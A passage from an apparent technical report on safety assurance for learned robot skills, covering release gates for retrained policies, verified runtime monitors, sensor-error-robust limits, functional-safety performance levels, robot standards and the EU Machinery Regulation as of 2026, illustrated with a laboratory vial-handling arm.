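The gate rejected every spoiled version, but this was almost certain because they performed 16 to 36% worse in testing, well beyond the 10% threshold. Its rejection of 22.5% of unaltered candidates is more informative. That share was zero in two training runs and 40% and 50% in the others. It is not strictly a false-alarm rate, because ordinary training can make a policy worse, so some of those rejections may have been right.

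Rollback never reversed an unaltered version, but it missed three cases, all in the same training run, where the drops stayed below the 15% threshold. In another test with weaker noise, average drops of up to 12.7% were also below the threshold and triggered no rollback. A laboratory that adopts such a rule accepts any loss smaller than 15%.

The gate can also let quality decline slowly. It compares each candidate only with the version before it, so five successive releases could each lose almost 10% and together lose about 41%. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version as well would prevent this. Since the gate measures only reward, a new transfer skill that is faster but presses harder might also pass. For the vial arm, the release test should count force violations and interventions by the monitor separately from reward, so that greater speed cannot offset them.

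## Can the monitor itself be trusted?

Retraining replaces the skill and leaves the monitor in place, so a laboratory's confidence in each new version depends largely on the monitor. The monitor's guarantee in turn depends on five conditions:

- The monitor's code does what its designers intended.
- The robot behaves like the model in the safety proof.
- The state estimates are accurate enough.
- Every check finishes on time.
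- A fault in the policy, or in the computer that runs it, does not disable the monitor too.

If one condition fails, the other four cannot make up for it. A correctly coded force limit is useless if the sensor wrongly reads zero. Even when all five hold, the monitor enforces only what its contract contains, so an upside-down vial still passes if the contract doesn't specify the vial's orientation.

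### Proving the code

Tests can cover only some of the situations a monitor may meet, but a proof can cover all of them. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The monitor receives the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It then works in three steps:

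1. It derives a risk level from the distance: safe, warning or danger.
2. It raises the level if necessary. Excess speed means at least a warning, excess force means at least danger, and an emergency signal means an emergency. Further violations can never lower the level.
3. It chooses the mildest action that the policy permits at that level.

| Risk level | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
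| Safe | Continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Lean has checked three main theorems about this monitor. They hold for every set of thresholds c and every reported state s:

- *policy soundness*: the policy permits action(c, s) at the level risk(c, s);
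- *safe continuation*: action(c, s) = continue ⇒ risk(c, s) = safe;
- *minimal intervention*: severity(action(c, s)) ≤ severity(a) for every permitted action a.

Minimal intervention resembles transparency. The monitor never stops the robot when the policy would be satisfied with a lower speed.

A careful reader could check the table by hand in a few minutes. The proofs are useful mainly because they are about the same definitions that Lean runs, so nobody has to show separately that a hand-written program matches the verified one. Users still have to trust Lean's compiler.

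All three theorems concern the risk the monitor has *computed*. If a sensor reports that a hand 20 centimetres away is 2 metres away, the monitor may compute the risk as "safe" and let the robot continue, and the theorems would still hold. They would also hold if someone typed a force limit of 150 newtons instead of 15. Rashid's proofs do not cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds. Rashid ran the monitor on seven written scenarios, not on a robot or live sensor data. The monitor also evaluates each state separately, so it cannot express a rule such as the vial contract's 30-second limit.

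The policy may also be wrong for some situations. It requires a protective stop when force is excessive, even if the arm has trapped someone's hand and should give way. Giving way is not one of the four actions. The proofs guarantee only that the monitor follows its policy, so someone still has to judge whether the policy is good.

### Checking the model against the robot

A proof that the arm will stop in time applies to a model of the arm. The path-following robot in the Simplex tests broke its 1-metre limit because its model ignored wheel slip and motor delay. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method uses the model to derive checks that show whether the real machine still matches it.

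*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, gives a short account of the logic. Engineers first prove a statement of the form

A → [α]P.

Here α is a program that describes both the controller's choices and the physics. The statement means that if the robot starts in a state that satisfies A, then P holds after every possible run of α. During operation, the monitor takes the measured state ω before a control cycle and the measured state ν after it, and tests whether α could have led from one to the other:

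(ω, ν) ∈ ⟦α⟧.

If ω satisfies A and the test passes, then ν satisfies P, because the proof covers every state that α can reach. Software does the difficult part of the derivation in advance and produces a formula in ordinary arithmetic. The monitor only has to fill in the measurements.

Suppose the proof for the vial arm assumes that the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared. While the arm is braking, the formula then includes the condition

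v⁺ ≤ v − 2t,

where v is the speed before the cycle, v⁺ the speed after it and t the length of the cycle. From 0.25 metres per second, the arm should be down to 0.15 after a cycle of 0.05 seconds. If the measured speed is 0.20, the brakes are delivering only half the assumed deceleration, and the braking distance from 0.25 is 31 millimetres instead of 16. A monitor that checked only commands would not notice, because the command to brake was correct.

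*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with the decision module in a Simplex design. Both can replace a bad command before it takes effect. ModelPlex monitors also come with a proof of their own correctness and cover the physics as well as the controller.

The monitor can check the physics only after the robot has moved. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the monitor detects a departure from the model at the earliest possible moment, and the robot could have recovered if the fallback had taken over when the departure began. But by the time the monitor detects the departure, the arm has lost one cycle, and the fallback may depend on the same weak brakes. A prudent designer would therefore assume a lower deceleration in the proof than the brakes normally deliver.

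The same paper extends the method to sensors with limited accuracy, where the monitor can check only whether the readings are *compatible* with the model. This makes some faults harder to detect. If each speed reading in the example may be wrong by 0.03 metres per second, the true speed before the cycle may have been as high as 0.28, and the model then allows 0.18 after it. A reading of 0.20 may mean a true speed as low as 0.17, so the brakes could be working properly. After another cycle of weak braking, the reading is 0.15 and the true speed is at least 0.12, but the model allows at most 0.08. Comparing readings two cycles apart therefore reveals the fault, but 0.05 seconds later than exact readings would.

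ModelPlex is most useful where engineers have a nearly accurate model, such as for an arm carrying a vial through free space. At the slot, where friction and stiffness are uncertain, a narrow model would often fail the check, and a model broad enough to pass would allow so many outcomes that engineers could prove little about it.

### Allowing for errors in the state estimate

The speed limit v ≤ αd from the collision filters assumes that the monitor knows the distance d to the wall. *Measurement-robust* control barrier functions replace this assumption with a bound on the error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduces a stricter form of the usual condition:

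dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh.

The monitor calculates h and dh/dt from the estimated state. The term a covers the effect of estimation error on the barrier itself, and b‖u‖ covers its effect on the predicted result of the command u, an effect that grows with the size of u. The resulting optimisation problem is no longer a quadratic program, but it is still efficient to solve.

For a flat wall, the condition has a simple form. If the estimated distance d̂ may be wrong by up to ε, b is zero, a is αε, and the speed limit becomes

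v ≤ α(d̂ − ε).

The monitor thus treats the wall as if it were closer by the largest possible error. With α = 2 per second and an estimated distance of 80 millimetres:

| Largest error (mm) | Permitted speed (m/s) | Closest approach, by the estimate (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 30 |

The last column matters most for the vial. With an error of up to 10 millimetres, the monitor keeps the arm at least an estimated 10 millimetres from any surface, so the arm cannot lower a vial into a slot with 2 millimetres of clearance. For the last part of the movement, the laboratory would need either a better sensor or limits on speed and force instead of the distance limit.

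Near a curved obstacle, the error also affects which direction leads away from the obstacle, so b is no longer zero. If the error is so large that the arm could be on either side of the obstacle, no movement is certain to increase the distance, and the condition may have no solution.

The guarantee also requires a trustworthy value of ε, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. The 2020 paper relates the worst-case error to the density of the training data. Suppose a network's position error is 2 millimetres at the nearest training example and can grow by at most 0.1 millimetres for each millimetre away from it. At a position 30 millimetres away, the error is at most 5 millimetres. The bound is larger where the training data has gaps, and adding examples there reduces it.

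This reasoning works if the camera image depends only on the position the network has to estimate. Glare, a new type of cap or a hand in front of the lens changes the image without moving the vial, and training on more closely spaced positions does not cover such changes. The paper leaves for future work the case where measurements do not determine the state. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) develops the approach into a method for constructing controllers with formal guarantees, but the guarantees also depend on a correct bound on the error.

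### Deadlines and shared computers

Published monitors usually come with an average computing time, while a guarantee needs the longest one. Suppose a monitor runs 250 times a second and misses its deadline once in a million cycles. It then misses one about every 67 minutes. If the vial meets a stiff slot at 0.02 metres per second and the monitor is 50 milliseconds late, the force can rise by

50,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 50 newtons

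if the arm keeps its speed, more than three times the limit in the contract.

Such delays are most likely when the monitor shares a computer with the policy, because the operating system may give the processor to another program or the VLA may fill the memory. A ModelPlex model can include the length of the control cycle, so that a late cycle counts as a violation, but a stalled monitor cannot report that it is late. Engineers therefore add a *watchdog*, a timer on separate hardware that stops the arm unless the monitor resets it in every cycle. The watchdog detects only missed resets, and a monitor that keeps processing the same frozen camera image still resets it on time. The reset should therefore require a completed check of new data.

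To find other faults that would disable both the policy and the monitor, an engineer can cause faults on purpose. The monitor should still be able to stop the arm if the engineer ends the policy's program, fills the memory or unplugs the camera.

Missing data are a particularly good test of a monitor. When position data were missing, Qin and colleagues' monitor used a default position that made it block every action. If the keep-out zone had been elsewhere, the same default would have made the monitor fail to detect any approach to the zone.

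### Performance levels

*Functional safety* is the branch of engineering that deals with whether protective functions work when needed. The main standard for machine control systems is ISO 13849. It assigns each safety function a *performance level* from a to e, which limits the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone.

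| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Equivalent in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | One in about 1 year |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | One in about 11 years |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | One in about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | One in about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | One in about 1,140 years |

The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. If people are rarely near the machine but could suffer an irreversible injury that they could hardly avoid, the standard's risk graph gives level d.

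To claim a level, a manufacturer must show how reliable the components are, how many of their dangerous faults the system detects, and how the design behaves when a part breaks. Robots commonly use a *Category 3* structure, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. For example, an emergency stop may have two contacts, two processors that compare results, and two ways to cut the motors' power.

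Two channels help only if they rarely fail together. Suppose each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If 2% of those failures affect both channels, shared causes alone disable the pair once in 5 million hours, which is within level d. If half do, as could happen with two programs on one computer, shared causes disable the pair once in 200,000 hours, and it can reach level b at best.

The failure rates in ISO 13849 apply to hardware that breaks. For software mistakes, the standard requires a controlled process of specification, review and testing. Both methods are hard to apply to a monitor that uses a neural network to recognise people. When the network overlooks a person in a white coat against a white wall, no component has broken, and a second processor running the same network will overlook the same person. A reviewer also cannot trace the requirement "detect every person" to particular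 lines of code.

Testing is unlikely to show that the network meets the limit for level d. If people approach the arm ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000, it misses one every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that misses occur less than once in a million hours, a laboratory would need about three million hours of testing without a miss. That would take a hundred arms running day and night almost three and a half years, and retraining the network would restart the count.

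Safety-rated devices avoid the problem by measuring something simpler. A safety laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters its field, so it does not need to recognise people. This causes false stops, such as when a trolley passes.

A rated protective stop and a research monitor may both appear as "stop" in a diagram, but they differ in almost every respect that matters for trust:

| | Rated protective stop | Research monitor on the policy's computer |
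|---|---|---|
| Input | Rated scanner or switch, often with two channels | Cameras and joint readings over an ordinary network |
| One hardware fault | The stop still works, or the machine stops | Policy and monitor may fail together |
| Response time | A stated maximum | Usually a measured average |
| Action | Stops the motors through a rated circuit | Sends a command that other software has to carry out |
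| What it can check | A few simple conditions | Identity, tilt, progress and other details of the task |

The vial arm needs both the rated stop, which protects people, and the research monitor, which protects the vial and the experiment. The research monitor may request a stop from the rated circuit, but it must not be able to cancel a stop or change the circuit's limits. Then, if the research monitor fails, the vial may break, but the rated stop still protects people.

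Robotics research gives little help with such ratings. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and that current research is slow to adopt the key safety standards.

### The robot standards in late 2026

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial arms on a fixed base. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of both parts, one covering the robot and the other its installation. They state functional-safety requirements for individual safety functions, such as a protective stop or a speed limit, and refer to performance levels. Because the requirement depends on what the function does, a learned speed limit would have to meet the same level as a conventional one, even though using a neural network makes this harder.

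Robots that balance on legs or wheels fall over when the power is cut, so cutting it is not enough to make them safe. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. The draft reached the committee-draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard was still unpublished and had no announced date.

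The draft standard's public scope contains no separate rule for learned safety functions, but the robots it covers may depend on them. Simple brakes can often bring an arm on a fixed base to rest, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops. If a neural network does the balancing, the protective stop depends on that network. Designers would have to rate the network for safety, add a conventional controller that can lower the robot safely to the ground, or keep people out of the area where it might fall. The scope also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids, so the standard would not fully cover a humanoid that carries vials of hydrochloric acid.

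### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, but probably not a commercial arm that a laboratory buys for routine work.

Several of its requirements for control systems resemble parts of a skill contract:

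- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe.
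- Where software ensures a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep them for a year.
- No part of a machine, and nothing it is holding, may fall or be ejected.

Under the strictest procedure, an independent *notified body* must assess the product before sale. This procedure applies to components and embedded systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly self-evolving. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Union justifies this by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The procedure does not apply to software that only carries out programmed functions and cannot learn or evolve.

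The law does not define "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also those that learned during training and then stay fixed. Most neural networks in machines belong to the second group. The recital on software does not settle which reading is correct, because a network with frozen weights has stopped learning, but nobody programmed its functions in the usual sense.

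For the vial arm, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| Design | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A VLA moves the arm, and a conventional safety controller stops it for people | The VLA ensures no safety function, so the special rule for self-evolving systems does not apply to it |
| A network that keeps learning decides whether a person is too close | A notified body has to assess it |
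| A network with fixed weights makes the same decision | Disputed |
| A monitor protects only the vial | Not a safety function, unless a broken vial could injure someone |

The regulation gives manufacturers a reason to keep the learned skill separate from the safety function. A laboratory that retrains the VLA but leaves the safety controller unchanged only has to show that the controller still covers the risks. Any update to a learned safety function, however, may require a new assessment.

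The dispute about fixed weights may matter less at first than it seems, because a manufacturer of a learned person detector should expect an outside assessment under either reading. Devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions, are on a second list. Manufacturers may assess their own products on this list if they fully apply *harmonised standards* that cover all the requirements. These are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose. Without them, a notified body is obligatory here too, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, noted in April. The Commission was then still preparing its first decision to recognise standards under the new regulation. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no recognised standards covering AI were available.

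The Commission's guide to the regulation could settle some of these questions, but the consultancy IBF Solutions says the available chapters are drafts that may still change.

A further change came in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It removes most of the overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, both of which would have covered a learned safety component in a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own standards for AI, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act to show conformity.

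Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers without firm AI-specific safeguards for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would show the driver why. The general safety requirements still apply from January 2027, and the recording rule would cover the forklift if its system counts as self-evolving. But the regulation provides for those records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, and it gives the driver no right to see them.
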